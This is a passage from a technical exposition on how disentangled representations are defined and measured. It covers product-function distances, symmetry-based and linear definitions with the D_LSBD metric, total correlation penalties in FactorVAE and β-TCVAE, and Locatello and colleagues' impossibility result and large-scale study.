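which penalises every pair whose codes are closer together than the factor combinations themselves. Zhang and Sugiyama call this contraction. It requires no training and is differentiable.

But this definition contains an implication, so an informative encoder can get a positive score. For example, the map from y to 0.01y, with y between 0 and 1, is injective because multiplying by 100 recovers y exactly. Yet the factor values 0 and 1, which are 1 apart, get codes only 0.01 apart, so this pair contributes 0.99. A map scores zero only if it never brings two combinations closer together, which is a stronger requirement than keeping them distinct.

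Zhang and Sugiyama defend the penalty by pointing out that codes so close together are harder to tell apart. This is a good reason if noise affects the codes, but the penalty makes the metric a poor test of whether the codes preserve information. In their experiment, codes equal to 0.01 times the factors scored 0.49 on mean contraction, while random codes scored 0.83.

Another translation of the same definition gives a metric that is zero if and only if the map is injective. It aggregates d(y, y′) over only the pairs with identical codes. But separating two codes by any amount removes their pair from the aggregate, so the metric jumps and gradient descent cannot use it.

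### The effect of scale

All five modularity metrics measure distances in the units of the codes, which are arbitrary. Suppose we divide both codes of m by ten. They still mix colour and shape in the same proportions, but every variance falls by a factor of 100. The mean-square distance drops from 5 to 0.05, and the score e⁻ˣ rises from 0.007 to 0.95. These figures are not in the paper but follow from its formula. If we divide only the second code by ten, which has the larger error, the distance falls to 1.04.

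This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, because 0.05 is not zero. But the theorem only establishes what a perfect score means. In Zhang and Sugiyama's experiment, random codes scored 0.78 on the variance metric. Three codes, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, would get this score, since each has a variance of 1/12. Numbers between 0 and 1 never have a variance above 1/4, so three codes in that range cannot score below 0.47, however badly they mix the factors.

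In an appendix, Zhang and Sugiyama note that the definitions still hold under any one-to-one relabelling, but the metrics are unchanged only under isometries, which preserve all distances. Shrinking a code, unlike shifting it, changes these distances. Zhang and Sugiyama do not discuss how rescaling affects the modularity scores.

Scale matters most when the metric is a training objective, because a network can reduce the distance almost to zero by shrinking its codes. Adding the contraction metric discourages this. At its original scale, m brings no two combinations closer together, so its contraction is zero. After m is divided by ten, the codes of the red circle and the blue square are 0.28 apart, while the combinations are 1.41 apart. With the maximum as aggregator, contraction therefore rises from 0 to 1.13, and the contraction score falls from 1 to 0.32.

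Scale could also affect comparisons between trained networks. On MPI3D, β-VAE had the best modularity score for the mean distance to the median, at 0.84 against 0.56 to 0.65 for the other networks, but the lowest score for mean contraction. Small codes would produce this combination, but so could codes that lose information.

### Variance shares and sensitivity analysis

To make the measure independent of a code's scale, we can divide the code's average variance within its slices by its total variance over all objects. For m, the first code takes the values 1, 3, 5 and 7, which have a variance of 5. Its average variance within colour slices is 1, so the ratio is 0.2. The second code also has a total variance of 5, but its average variance within shape slices is 4, so the ratio is 0.8.

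These shares are easier to interpret than a distance of 5. The first code of m should represent colour, and shape causes only 20 per cent of its variance. The second should represent shape, but colour causes 80 per cent of its variance, so both codes mainly represent colour.

Statisticians use the same quantities in global sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input of a model contributes to the variation of its output. The starting point is an identity:

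total variance = variance of the slice means + mean of the slice variances.

For the first code, the slice means are 2 and 6. Their variance is 4, and adding the mean slice variance of 1 gives the total variance of 5. If the inputs are independent, the variance of the slice means divided by the total variance is the first-order Sobol index. *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) gives an equivalent formula, the total variance minus the mean slice variance, all divided by the total variance. The share of a code is therefore one minus the Sobol index of its own factor. The indices for m are 0.8 for colour in the first code and 0.2 for shape in the second.

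Mazo calls the mean slice variance, before division, the total index of all the other inputs. It is zero if and only if the output does not depend on those inputs. The mean-square product distance is therefore the sum, over the codes, of each code's total sensitivity to the factors it should not depend on.

The two first-order Sobol indices of a code need not add up to 1, because a code can depend on a combination of factors. Suppose a code is 1 for red squares and blue circles and 0 for the other two objects. It takes each value equally often within every colour and every shape, so both indices are 0, and its share is 1 whichever factor we assign it to.

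This interpretation fails when the factors are dependent. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) notes that the first-order effects can then add up to more than the total variance. Suppose each factor in the earlier table of cows and camels is 0 or 1, and a code is their sum. Either factor alone explains 90 per cent of the code's variance, so the code's share is only 0.1 for either factor. The code therefore looks nearly modular even though it depends equally on both.

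An older metric, from *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018), corrects for scale in a similar way. It divides each code by its standard deviation over the full data, then measures the code's variance with one factor fixed. *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) applies this metric, estimating the standard deviation from 5,000 images and the variance from batches of 200.

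Dividing by the total variance also has drawbacks. The share of a constant code is 0/0, so we have to treat such codes separately. A code that varies only slightly counts as much as one that carries most of the information. Other kinds of relabelling can still change the shares. If we replace the first code's values 1, 3, 5 and 7 with 0, 0.1, 1 and 1.1, the code still distinguishes the same four objects, but its share falls from 0.2 to 0.01. Any metric based on distances between codes depends partly on how the encoder spaces them.

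### Finding the best assignment of codes to factors

If an encoder is exactly modular, we can find the factor each code represents by checking which codes stay constant. An imperfect encoder may fail every check, so we instead look for the assignment of codes to factors with the smallest distance. Zhang and Sugiyama mention this search as future work. When there are as many codes as factors, it is a standard problem that can be solved quickly.

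We make a table with a row for each code and a column for each factor. Each entry is the average variance of that code within the slices of that factor. An assignment picks exactly one entry from each row and each column, and its distance is the sum of these entries. Finding the smallest sum is the assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves in time cubic in the number of codes. For ten codes, this takes roughly a thousand steps and avoids comparing every possible assignment. The method also works for the other four metrics, since each is a sum of per-code errors.

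In Zhang and Sugiyama's experiment with reordered codes, each row of the table would contain one zero and two entries of 0.1. The best assignment picks the three zeros, which raises the score from 0.74 to 1. Reordering does not help m, because both of its codes have an average variance of 1 within colour slices and 4 within shape slices, so either assignment gives 5. If the codes have different scales, filling the table with shares is better, because otherwise the codes with the largest variances dominate the choice of assignment.

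The mean square also makes it easier to group codes, as in Zhang and Sugiyama's example of three numbers for two factors. The variance of a vector is the sum of the variances of its components, so the amount the middle number adds to the distance depends on which factor we assign it to, but not on the other numbers assigned to that factor. We should therefore compute its variance within each factor's slices and assign it to the factor with the smaller variance, without searching through groupings. This does not work for the radius, because the radius of a set of vectors is not the sum of the radii of their components.

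## Disentanglement as a property of symmetries

The product distance depends on a list of factors chosen beforehand, and a different list can change whether the same encoder is judged disentangled, as with the rotated codes. Higgins and colleagues wanted a principled way to decide what counts as a factor. They took it from physics, where researchers study a system through its symmetries, the transformations that change some of its properties and leave others unchanged.

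### A grid world and its transformations

Their example is a world with a single object on an N × N grid. The object can step up, down, left or right, and it can change colour one step at a time around a circle of N hues. When it steps off one edge of the grid, it reappears at the opposite edge.

These moves and their combinations form a group. A group is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, an inverse for every member, and the result of performing any two members in succession. Wrapping ensures that every move has an inverse. On a grid with hard edges, a step right would do nothing in the last column, so no single move could undo it from every column.

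The horizontal shifts form a group, G₁, with N members. The vertical shifts form G₂ and the colour changes form G₃. The full group G is their direct product, G₁ × G₂ × G₃. Each member of G is a triple, such as "two columns right, one row up, three hues on", and two triples combine entry by entry.

A group acts on a set when each transformation t sends every element y of the set to an element t·y, and combining two transformations has the same effect as applying them one after the other. Here G acts on Y, the N³ combinations of column, row and hue. Higgins and colleagues call a representation disentangled, with respect to a given way of splitting G into a direct product, if it meets three conditions:

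1. G also acts on the set of code combinations Z.
2. The map m is equivariant: m(t·y) = t·m(y) for every transformation t and every combination y.
3. Z splits into parts Z₁ × … × Zₙ, and only the transformations in Gᵢ move Zᵢ.

Under the second condition, moving the object and then encoding the image gives the same codes as encoding the image and then applying the move to the codes.

Higgins and colleagues trained CCI-VAE, a variational autoencoder, on images of such a world. Its codes were roughly proportional to column, row and hue, so each move shifted one code and left the other two unchanged. But the network did not preserve the wrapping, because it placed the first and last columns at opposite ends of a line.

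### The linear version

A stricter version of the definition requires each transformation to act on the codes by matrix multiplication. Higgins and colleagues argue that an agent could then learn the effects of its actions more efficiently. For an object in column p and row q with hue c, they give the example

m(p, q, c) = (e^(2πip/N), e^(2πiq/N), e^(2πic/N)).

Each code is a complex number on the unit circle, or equivalently a pair of real numbers, the cosine and sine of an angle. Moving one step right multiplies the first code by e^(2πi/N), which rotates it by 1/N of a full turn, and leaves the other two codes unchanged.

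A single real number per factor would not be enough. The only linear transformations of one number are multiplications by a constant k. Since N steps right bring the object back to where it started, kᴺ must equal 1 (unless the code is always zero), so k is 1 or −1. The code can then take at most two values, which is too few for three or more columns. But with enough numbers, any factor with finitely many values has a linear code. We can represent each value by a list of zeros with a single 1 in its own position, and any rearrangement of the values then permutes the entries.

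Linearity alone does not separate the factors. For example, the code e^(2πi(p+c)/N) turns by 1/N of a circle both at each step right and at each change of hue, so it violates the third condition.

### The case for starting from transformations

Higgins and colleagues argue that their definition resolves several disputes. It replaces the vague notion of a "generative factor" with whatever a single subgroup changes. It also leaves open the size of each part, which is the subject of the dispute over compactness, so the colour part can be one number for hue or three for red, green and blue.

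The parts need not correspond to individual numbers in the representation either. If Z is a vector space, a part can be any suitable subspace. The codes rotated by 45°, which Zhang and Sugiyama reject, therefore count as disentangled under this definition. A horizontal move shifts them along one diagonal and a vertical move shifts them along the other, so we can take these diagonals as the two parts.

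The definition also excludes some separations that look natural, such as splitting the orientation of a solid object into rotations about the x, y and z axes. In a direct product, transformations from different subgroups give the same result in either order, but rotations about different axes may not. For example, a 90° turn about the x axis moves an arrow from the z axis to the y axis, and a 90° turn about the y axis then leaves it there. In the opposite order, the arrow ends up along the x axis. The group of 3D rotations is therefore not the direct product of the rotations about the three axes, so a single part of the representation must represent the whole orientation, although it can still be separate from the part for colour.

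The definition based on product functions allows this split. Someone could take three angles as the factors and build a product function from them, at least away from orientations that several sets of angles describe.

### From equivariance to product functions and back

Zhang and Sugiyama use category theory to treat the two definitions as one idea applied to different kinds of map. We can also derive the connection directly. Suppose that G = G₁ × G₂, that G₁ changes only the first factor and G₂ only the second, and that each subgroup can take its factor from any value to any other. Let m satisfy the definition of Higgins and colleagues.

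Take two combinations in the same slice, (y₁, y₂) and (y₁, y₂′). Some transformation t₂ in G₂ takes y₂ to y₂′, so equivariance gives

m(y₁, y₂′) = t₂·m(y₁, y₂).

Since t₂ does not move Z₁, the two combinations have the same first code. The first code therefore depends only on the first factor. The same argument works for the second code, so m is a product function.

The argument fails if a subgroup cannot reach every value of its factor. Suppose the objects in the grid world also differ in shape, but no transformation turns a square into a circle. An encoder could output the column for squares and the column plus one for circles, wrapping at the edge. Moving an object one step right adds one to the output for either shape, so the code is equivariant. But the code depends on shape as well as position, so it is not modular.

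Equivariance does not imply informativeness either. An encoder that gives every image the same codes satisfies the three conditions if we let every transformation leave Z unchanged. Requiring each subgroup to change its part of Z would rule this out, but it would still not guarantee informativeness. On a grid with four columns, for example, a code for whether the column number is odd or even changes at every horizontal step but does not identify the column.

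For the converse, let m be an injective product function with components m₁₁ and m₂₂. Higgins and colleagues note that when m is injective, we can define an action on the codes in its image by t·m(y) = m(t·y). Injectivity is needed here because two combinations with the same codes could otherwise require different results. Writing out the components gives

(t₁, t₂)·(m₁₁(y₁), m₂₂(y₂)) = (m₁₁(t₁·y₁), m₂₂(t₂·y₂)),

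so t₁ moves only the first code and t₂ only the second. We can let the transformations leave any values that a code never takes where they are.

A product function that is not injective may have no such action. Suppose a code is 0 in the first of four columns and 1 in the others, and a step right from the fourth column wraps around to the first. A step from the second column to the third should keep the code at 1, but a step from the fourth to the first should change it from 1 to 0. Since the code starts at 1 in both cases, no rule on the codes alone can reproduce the step.

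The two definitions therefore agree when the encoder is informative, each factor's subgroup reaches every value of that factor, and we have fixed the parts of the code. The linear version requires more. CCI-VAE learned codes that separate the factors, but these codes lie on a line, so no linear transformation can bring the last column back to the first.

### Measuring linear disentanglement

In *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2022), Tonnaer, Pérez Rey and colleagues turn the linear definition into a metric, D_LSBD. Suppose we can produce every image by applying a known transformation t to one reference image x₀. If the encoder f is equivariant, undoing the transformation in code space always gives the code of the reference image. The metric measures how far an encoder is from this ideal:

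D_LSBD = infimum over ρ of the mean over t of ‖ρ(t)⁻¹ f(t·x₀) − M‖².

Here ρ assigns a matrix to each transformation, and M is the mean of the codes after we undo the transformations. The infimum is over every ρ that is consistent with the group and makes each subgroup act only on its own part of the code. The best score is zero.

For factors that behave like rotations of a circle, Tonnaer and colleagues compute an approximation:

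1. To isolate one factor, they take each image's code and subtract the mean code of all images that share its values for the other factors.
2. They use principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the remaining codes vary most, and project the codes onto them.
3. They rotate each projected code back by its known angle times a whole number ω, and measure the variance of the results.
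4. They repeat this for a range of ω, such as −10 to 10, and keep the smallest variance. The final score is the average over the factors.

A small example has one factor, the column on a wrapping grid with four columns. One encoder places the four codes around a circle in column order, while another uses the same four points in the wrong order.

| Column | Angle | Ordered code | Undone, ω = 1 | Scrambled code | Undone, ω = 1 | Undone, ω = 2 |
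|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 90° | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | 180° | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |
| 4 | 270° | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Variance | | | 0 | | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The ordered codes score 0. The scrambled codes score 0.5, which is the best score any ω gives them. No matrix could produce the scrambled order exactly, because a linear map that takes (1, 0) to (−1, 0) must take (−1, 0) back to (1, 0), but the third column has the code (0, 1).

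Both encoders have a product distance of zero because there are no other factors their codes could depend on. D_LSBD therefore also penalises how an encoder arranges the values of a single factor.

### Two spreads around a best fit

The mean-square product distance and D_LSBD are both variances around the best fit from a family of perfect maps. The connection is closer than it looks. Tonnaer and colleagues choose the norm so that the matrices ρ(t) preserve lengths, which means that

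‖ρ(t)⁻¹ f(t·x₀) − M‖ = ‖f(t·x₀) − ρ(t)M‖.

The right-hand side compares the encoder with the map that sends t to ρ(t)M. Each part of this map depends on only one component of t, so it is a product function. With the same parts and norm, the product distance is therefore at most the spread that D_LSBD minimises. In this map, one starting point and one matrix determine the positions of all 64 columns, which an ordinary product function can place anywhere.

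The norm also gives each part of the code a mean squared length of 1, so a network cannot improve its score by shrinking its codes, as it can with the product distance.

D_LSBD does not require specifying which numbers belong to which factor. Two years earlier, in *A Metric for Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020), Pérez Rey, Tonnaer and colleagues tested a first version on ideal codes made of the cosine and sine of two angles. The score was practically zero, and it remained so after a random linear transformation mixed the four numbers. The same mixing would generally raise the product distance, because each number would then depend on both factors.

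The approximation can also miss mixing that no linear transformation could remove. Suppose the position code is a point on a circle, plus a point that goes around a smaller circle twice as the hue completes one cycle, while the colour code is a point on a full-sized circle. When we isolate position, the subtraction removes the influence of hue on the position code. When we isolate hue, the projection keeps the two largest directions, which belong to the colour code, and discards the smaller circle. The score is therefore zero even though the position code depends on hue. Tonnaer and colleagues describe their approximation as an upper bound on D_LSBD, but this example shows that a score of zero does not guarantee linear disentanglement.

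### Which networks learn linear symmetries

Tonnaer and colleagues tested the metric on five image datasets. Three have two circular factors with 64 values each, giving 4,096 images per dataset. In Square, a white square moves horizontally and vertically across a wrapping background. In Arrow, an arrow rotates and changes hue, and in Airplane, a 3D airplane model does the same. The other two datasets show many objects from all sides. One has 626 airplane models from ModelNet40, each at 64 angles, and the other has the 100 household objects of COIL-100, each at 72 angles.

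They compared eight earlier autoencoder methods, including β-VAE and FactorVAE, with a method by Quessard, Barrett and Clements that learns transformations. They also tested their own LSBD-VAE, which uses a circle as the code for each circular factor and adds a version of the metric to its training loss. LSBD-VAE needs some images labelled with the transformations between them. The table gives the mean D_LSBD over ten runs, where lower is better.

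| Dataset | Best of eight earlier methods | Quessard and colleagues | LSBD-VAE, no labels | LSBD-VAE, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.63 | 1.69 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Arrow | 1.01 | 1.18 | 1.63 | 0.00 |
| Airplane | 0.99 | 0.56 | 1.17 | 0.13 |
| ModelNet40 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| COIL-100 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

LSBD-VAE easily outperforms the earlier methods, but only with labels. A circular code space alone did not help. The comparison also favours LSBD-VAE, because Tonnaer and colleagues give it the group and train it on nearly the same quantity that they then measure, which they acknowledge is not entirely fair. The results still establish that a network can learn linear disentanglement and that the earlier methods do not produce it by accident.

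The need for labels fits a 2019 proof by Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, which Tonnaer and colleagues cite, that one cannot infer such representations from unlabelled images without the transformations between them. But fairly few labels are enough. On Square, the score reached zero with 512 labelled pairs, which cover a quarter of the images. Arrow needed 768 pairs, and Airplane scored 0.15 with 256. Training on 50 random walks of 100 images each, like those an agent might record as it explores, gave scores of 0.005 on Square, 0.016 on Arrow and 0.19 on Airplane.

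Tonnaer and colleagues say that methods with good D_LSBD scores also do well on many older metrics. On ModelNet40, this holds for Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score, where 1 is best. LSBD-VAE with labels scored 0.95, and no other method exceeded 0.57. But on COIL-100, LSBD-VAE with labels had the best D_LSBD and the worst modularity score, 0.80 against 0.97 to 0.99 for the other methods.

One possible reason is that no transformation in the group turns one object into another. Tonnaer and colleagues compute D_LSBD separately for each object, with its own reference image, and then average the scores. The metric therefore doesn't penalize a network that starts the angle code at a different point on the circle for each object. This code depends on the object as well as the angle, like the position code that differed between squares and circles.

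### Choosing the group and its parts

The definition replaces a list of factors with a group and a way of splitting it, and someone still has to supply both. Higgins and colleagues assume that the world has a "natural" decomposition, but it cannot be identified from the group alone. In the grid world, we could replace the two moves "step right" and "change hue" with "step right" and "step right and change hue". Each new move generates a group with N members, and every combination of column shift and hue change arises in exactly one way from the two, so this direct product is as valid as the original. An encoder is disentangled with respect to this split if its codes are the hue and the column number minus the hue number, wrapped at the edge, even though the second code depends on both column and hue.

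A group may also split more finely than intended. With six columns, the group of horizontal shifts is the direct product of a two-member group and a three-member group. Higgins and colleagues say that this can happen whenever N is not prime, and give N = 4 as an example, but that is a mistake. In a product of two two-member groups, applying any transformation twice returns to the start, whereas a one-column shift on a ring of four columns must be applied four times.

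They leave the search for the natural decomposition to future work, and suggest that agents could find it by acting. By moving, for example, an agent could learn that gravity makes vertical movement different from horizontal movement. Tonnaer and colleagues concede that knowing the group is a strong assumption, but reply that experts often know which factors are cyclic and that an agent can record its own actions.

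Recent methods differ in how much the designer must specify. *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) uses the definition of Higgins and colleagues as a training penalty for a model that predicts the effects of actions. The designer lists the code coordinates that each action should leave unchanged, and the penalty grows with the predicted change in them. *Learning Group Actions In Disentangled Latent Image Representations* (2025) removes this manual step by learning which parts of the code a transformation changes and how it changes them, but someone must still choose the transformations used in training.

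*Representation Learning for Equivariant Inference with Guarantees* (Ordoñez-Apraez, Kostić et al., 2025) does not require the group to be a direct product. It starts from a known finite group and uses a standard theorem to divide the codes into parts that the group never mixes. For a mirror reflection, one part stays the same and the other changes sign. However, one transformation may move several parts at once, so the parts need not correspond to separate factors such as colour and position. The method matched or outperformed other symmetry-based methods in predicting quantities such as a robot's momentum, which supports the usefulness of the split but not its interpretation.

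### Factors that form no group

Many changes have no inverse. In *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (2023), Dean, Alonso and Mondragón prove that an agent's actions form a group that acts on the world exactly when every action is possible in every state and has a single inverse that works from all states.

A single wall can stop an agent's moves from forming a group. On a wrapping 2 × 2 grid, the moves amount to four distinct transformations, which form a group. Dean and colleagues add a wall and let blocked moves do nothing. A step to the right then takes the agent from one square to its neighbour, but leaves it in place if it starts in that neighbour, beside the wall. Both starting squares lead to the same result, so no action can undo the step from both. The number of distinct transformations rises from 4 to 26, or to 59 if the agent may not attempt blocked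 moves at all. The algebra therefore depends on how blocked moves are treated as well as on the world.

Dean and colleagues reply by extending the definition to monoids, which are like groups but do not require inverses, and to systems in which some actions are undefined in some states. However, to show that the equivariant map splits into separate parts, they assume that each part takes only its own factor as input. For monoids, the slice argument given earlier can justify this assumption, because it requires no inverses, only a chain of transformations, in either direction, between any two values of a factor. Eating an apple is irreversible, but it connects "apple" with "no apple", so the codes for the other factors must be the same in both states.

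Symmetries are harder to justify for unordered categories such as shape. We could arrange square, circle and triangle in a ring and define a transformation that moves each shape to the next. The symmetry-based definition would then apply, and for informative encoders it would impose the same requirement as modularity. But this transformation doesn't occur in the world. We would have invented it to fit a factor we had already chosen, which gives up the main advantage of starting from symmetries.

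A symmetry may also hold in only some places. In *Groupoid-Based Internal State Representations for Reinforcement Learning with Local Symmetries* (2026), Opperman, Alonso and Mondragón object that both symmetry-based learning and classical disentanglement assume transformations that apply the same way everywhere. They instead use groupoids, whose transformations are reversible but link particular states. Two transformations combine only if one begins where the other ends. Their agent treats two states as equivalent when it can match their available actions, outcomes and rewards, and it shares what it learns between them. In large or dense environments with many partial symmetries, it learned faster than standard Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning method. The gain comes from merging equivalent states, whereas disentanglement aims to give each factor its own code.

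## Disentanglement as statistical independence and recovery of the true factors

To check for a product function we need to know the factors, and to check for equivariance we need to know the transformations. An older approach needs neither, because it tests whether the codes are statistically independent, which we can do on unlabelled images. If the factors are independent and each code depends on only one of them, the codes must be independent too. In 1992 Schmidhuber tried to learn independent codes, also called factorial codes, with an autoencoder by penalising any code that the other codes could predict.

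### Total correlation

The usual measure of dependence among several codes is total correlation. Let q(z₁, z₂) be the joint distribution of the codes over a dataset, and let q(z₁) and q(z₂) be the distributions of the single codes, which statisticians call marginals. Then

total correlation = KL(q(z₁, z₂) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)) = E[log(q(z₁, z₂) / (q(z₁)q(z₂)))],

where E is the average over codes drawn from q(z₁, z₂). KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only if they are identical. Total correlation is therefore zero exactly when the codes are independent. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

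Suppose the encoder m′ produces codes for the pictures of cows and camels. The two common pairs of codes have probability 0.45 each, and the two rare pairs have probability 0.05 each. Under independence, each of the four pairs would have probability 0.25. The total correlation is therefore 2 × 0.45 log(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 log(0.05/0.25), or about 0.37 nats.

Like the product distance, total correlation is a distance to the nearest product, but here the product is a distribution rather than a function. For any distributions r₁ and r₂ of the single codes,

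KL(q(z₁, z₂) ‖ r₁r₂) = total correlation + KL(q(z₁) ‖ r₁) + KL(q(z₂) ‖ r₂).

The last two terms are never negative, and both are zero when r₁ and r₂ are the marginals. The product of the marginals is therefore the nearest product distribution, and total correlation is the divergence from the joint distribution to that product.

Total correlation stays the same if we apply a separate invertible function to each code, such as dividing it by ten.

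### The penalties in FactorVAE and β-TCVAE

The encoder of a variational autoencoder maps each image x to a distribution over codes, q(z|x). The training loss includes a penalty, KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)), where p(z) is a standard normal distribution with independent components. β-VAE multiplies this penalty by β > 1, which often separates the factors better but makes the reconstructions worse.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, explained both effects by splitting the average penalty into three parts:

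1. the mutual information between the image and its codes
2. the total correlation of the codes
3. the sum of the divergences KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)) for the single codes.

β-VAE gives all three parts more weight. Penalising mutual information removes details of the image from the codes, which explains the poor reconstructions. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed β-TCVAE, which increases only the weight on total correlation. Kim and Mnih independently arrived at an equivalent objective, FactorVAE, in *Disentangling by Factorising*.

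The two methods differ in how they estimate total correlation, which is hard to compute because q(z) depends on the whole dataset. FactorVAE shuffles the values of each code separately among the images in a batch, which breaks the dependence between codes but keeps their marginals. A second network learns to distinguish the original code vectors from the shuffled ones, and FactorVAE uses its output to estimate the total correlation. β-TCVAE estimates q(z) from each training batch with a weighted formula. This estimate is biased but needs no second network.

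Chen and colleagues tested their method on two image datasets with independent factors. Among the networks they trained with it, those with lower total correlation tended to have higher disentanglement scores.

But a low total correlation is not enough for disentanglement. Kim and Mnih point out that an encoder that ignores the image and draws its codes at random from p(z) has a total correlation of zero. The reconstruction term in the loss penalizes such an encoder, because no decoder could rebuild the image from its codes.

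### Independent codes can mix the factors

An informative encoder with a total correlation of zero may still not be a product function. Normal distributions give simple examples because their total correlation has an exact formula, which *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) states for any number of codes. For two codes with correlation ρ, the total correlation is −½ log(1 − ρ²).

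Suppose two factors, y₁ and y₂, each have mean 0 and variance 1. The table compares an encoder that leaves them unchanged with one that rotates them by 45°, giving the codes (y₁ − y₂)/√2 and (y₁ + y₂)/√2.

| Correlation of factors | Encoder | Total correlation (nats) | Product function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0 | yes |
| 0 | rotated | 0 | no |
| 0.8 | unchanged | 0.51 | yes |
| 0.8 | rotated | 0 | no |

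The covariance of the rotated codes is half the difference between the variances of the factors. Since these variances are equal, the rotated codes are uncorrelated, and if they are jointly normal, they are also independent. Each code still depends on both factors. When the factors are independent, fixing y₁ leaves a variance of 0.5 in the first code, and fixing y₂ leaves 0.5 in the second, so the mean-square product distance is 1.

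When the factors have a correlation of 0.8, total correlation ranks the encoders in the wrong order. It is 0.51 nats for the unchanged factors and zero for the rotated ones.

If an encoder is modular and informative, each code is an invertible function of its own factor. Applying an invertible function to each factor separately does not change their total correlation, so the codes have the same total correlation as the factors. Zero is therefore the right target for a total correlation penalty only if the factors are independent. Kim and Mnih assume that they are, and concede that this assumption suits synthetic data better than most realistic data.

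### Why independence cannot identify the factors

The rotation is undetectable because the joint distribution of two independent standard normal factors looks the same from every direction. Most other distributions change when rotated. If each factor is uniform, for example, the combinations fill a square, and rotating it by 45° gives a diamond. The codes are then dependent, since when one takes an extreme value, the other must be near the middle of its range. Independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering independent signals from mixtures of them, relies on this. If the mixing is linear and the signals are not normally distributed, independence is enough to recover them.

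Image generators, however, are not linear. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that independence is not enough in general to recover the true factors. If there are at least two factors, and they are continuous and independent, then infinitely many invertible functions φ turn them into new variables with the same joint distribution, although almost everywhere each new variable depends on every factor.

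The proof constructs φ in four steps:

1. Replace each factor's value by the probability of a smaller value. This makes every factor uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Transform each uniform variable into a standard normal one.
3. Rotate the result with a matrix that has no zero entries. The variables are still independent and standard normal, but each now depends on all the factors.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

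For two uniform factors and a rotation by 45°, φ leaves (0.5, 0.5) unchanged but sends (0.5, 0.9) to about (0.18, 0.82). Changing only the second factor therefore changes both new variables.

If a generator g produces images from the factors y, then the generator g∘φ⁻¹ produces the same images, with the same probabilities, from the factors φ(y). An encoder that separates the factors y mixes the factors φ(y), and vice versa, so no method that uses only images can separate the factors in both cases. This remains true with unlimited data, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains.

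In their category-theoretical paper, Zhang and Sugiyama restate the theorem as the fact that marginals do not determine a joint distribution. Here the marginals are the distribution of the factors and the distribution of the images. The two descriptions agree on both marginals but match factors to images differently. The theorem is stronger than this restatement because it also shows that the wrong match can be one-to-one and mix all the factors.

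The assumption that the factors are continuous matters, because independence can be enough to identify discrete factors. Suppose two independent binary factors equal 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4. Their four combinations have probabilities 0.12, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.42. A two-by-two table of probabilities describes independent factors only if its two diagonals have equal products, and the only way to pair these four numbers into equal products is 0.12 × 0.42 = 0.18 × 0.28. Every table with these diagonals gives the original factors, perhaps swapped or relabelled. If all four probabilities were 0.25, independence would not identify the factors, because every arrangement of the table would meet the condition.

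The theorem also doesn't rule out success in practice, because it covers all possible generators, while real ones may have structure that a method could exploit. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires inductive biases (built-in preferences for some solutions over others) that match the data.

### A test of 12,000 networks

Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 networks to find out whether existing methods had suitable biases. They used six methods, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, with six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per strength, on seven image datasets. A seed determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the study, covers more than 14,000 networks and eight datasets.

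The choice of method explained on average only 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with a good seed and a bad penalty strength often beat one with a bad seed and a good penalty strength. Some methods might have done better with other penalty strengths, since the team fixed the six values in advance.

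This luck would matter less if we could recognise the good networks without knowing the factors. Locatello and colleagues tried several measures that need no labels, including reconstruction error and total correlation, but none was reliable. They also tried reusing the method and penalty strength that scored best on one dataset. With a new seed on the same dataset and metric, this did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7 per cent of trials. The figure fell to 59.3 per cent on a different dataset, and to 54.9 per cent when the metric changed too.

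Most of the penalties apply to codes sampled from q(z|x), but researchers usually use the mean of that distribution as the representation. As the penalty grew, the total correlation of the sampled codes generally fell, as intended, but that of the means generally rose. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises correlation between the means.

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether disentanglement makes later learning easier. They trained simple classifiers to predict the factors from the codes, and divided the classifiers' accuracy after 100 examples by their accuracy after 10,000. Networks with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a higher ratio. They advise caution about this result because few of their networks were well disentangled and they did not test other possible benefits, such as interpretability and fairness.

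### When the encoder is random

If an encoder's output is random, the factor-to-code map gives a distribution p(z₁, z₂|y₁, y₂) for each factor combination instead of a single code. To define modularity for such an encoder, it is not enough to require that each code's distribution depend only on its own factor. Suppose an encoder adds the result of one coin toss to both the colour code and the shape code. Each code's distribution still depends only on its own factor, but the two codes share the same noise, which cannot be detected from their separate distributions.

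Zhang and Sugiyama therefore first require the codes to be conditionally independent given the factors. Standard variational autoencoders meet this condition if the factors fully determine the image, because their encoders sample each code separately. This condition differs from zero total correlation. The codes of m′ for cows and camels meet it, because the factors fully determine them, but their total correlation is 0.37 nats.

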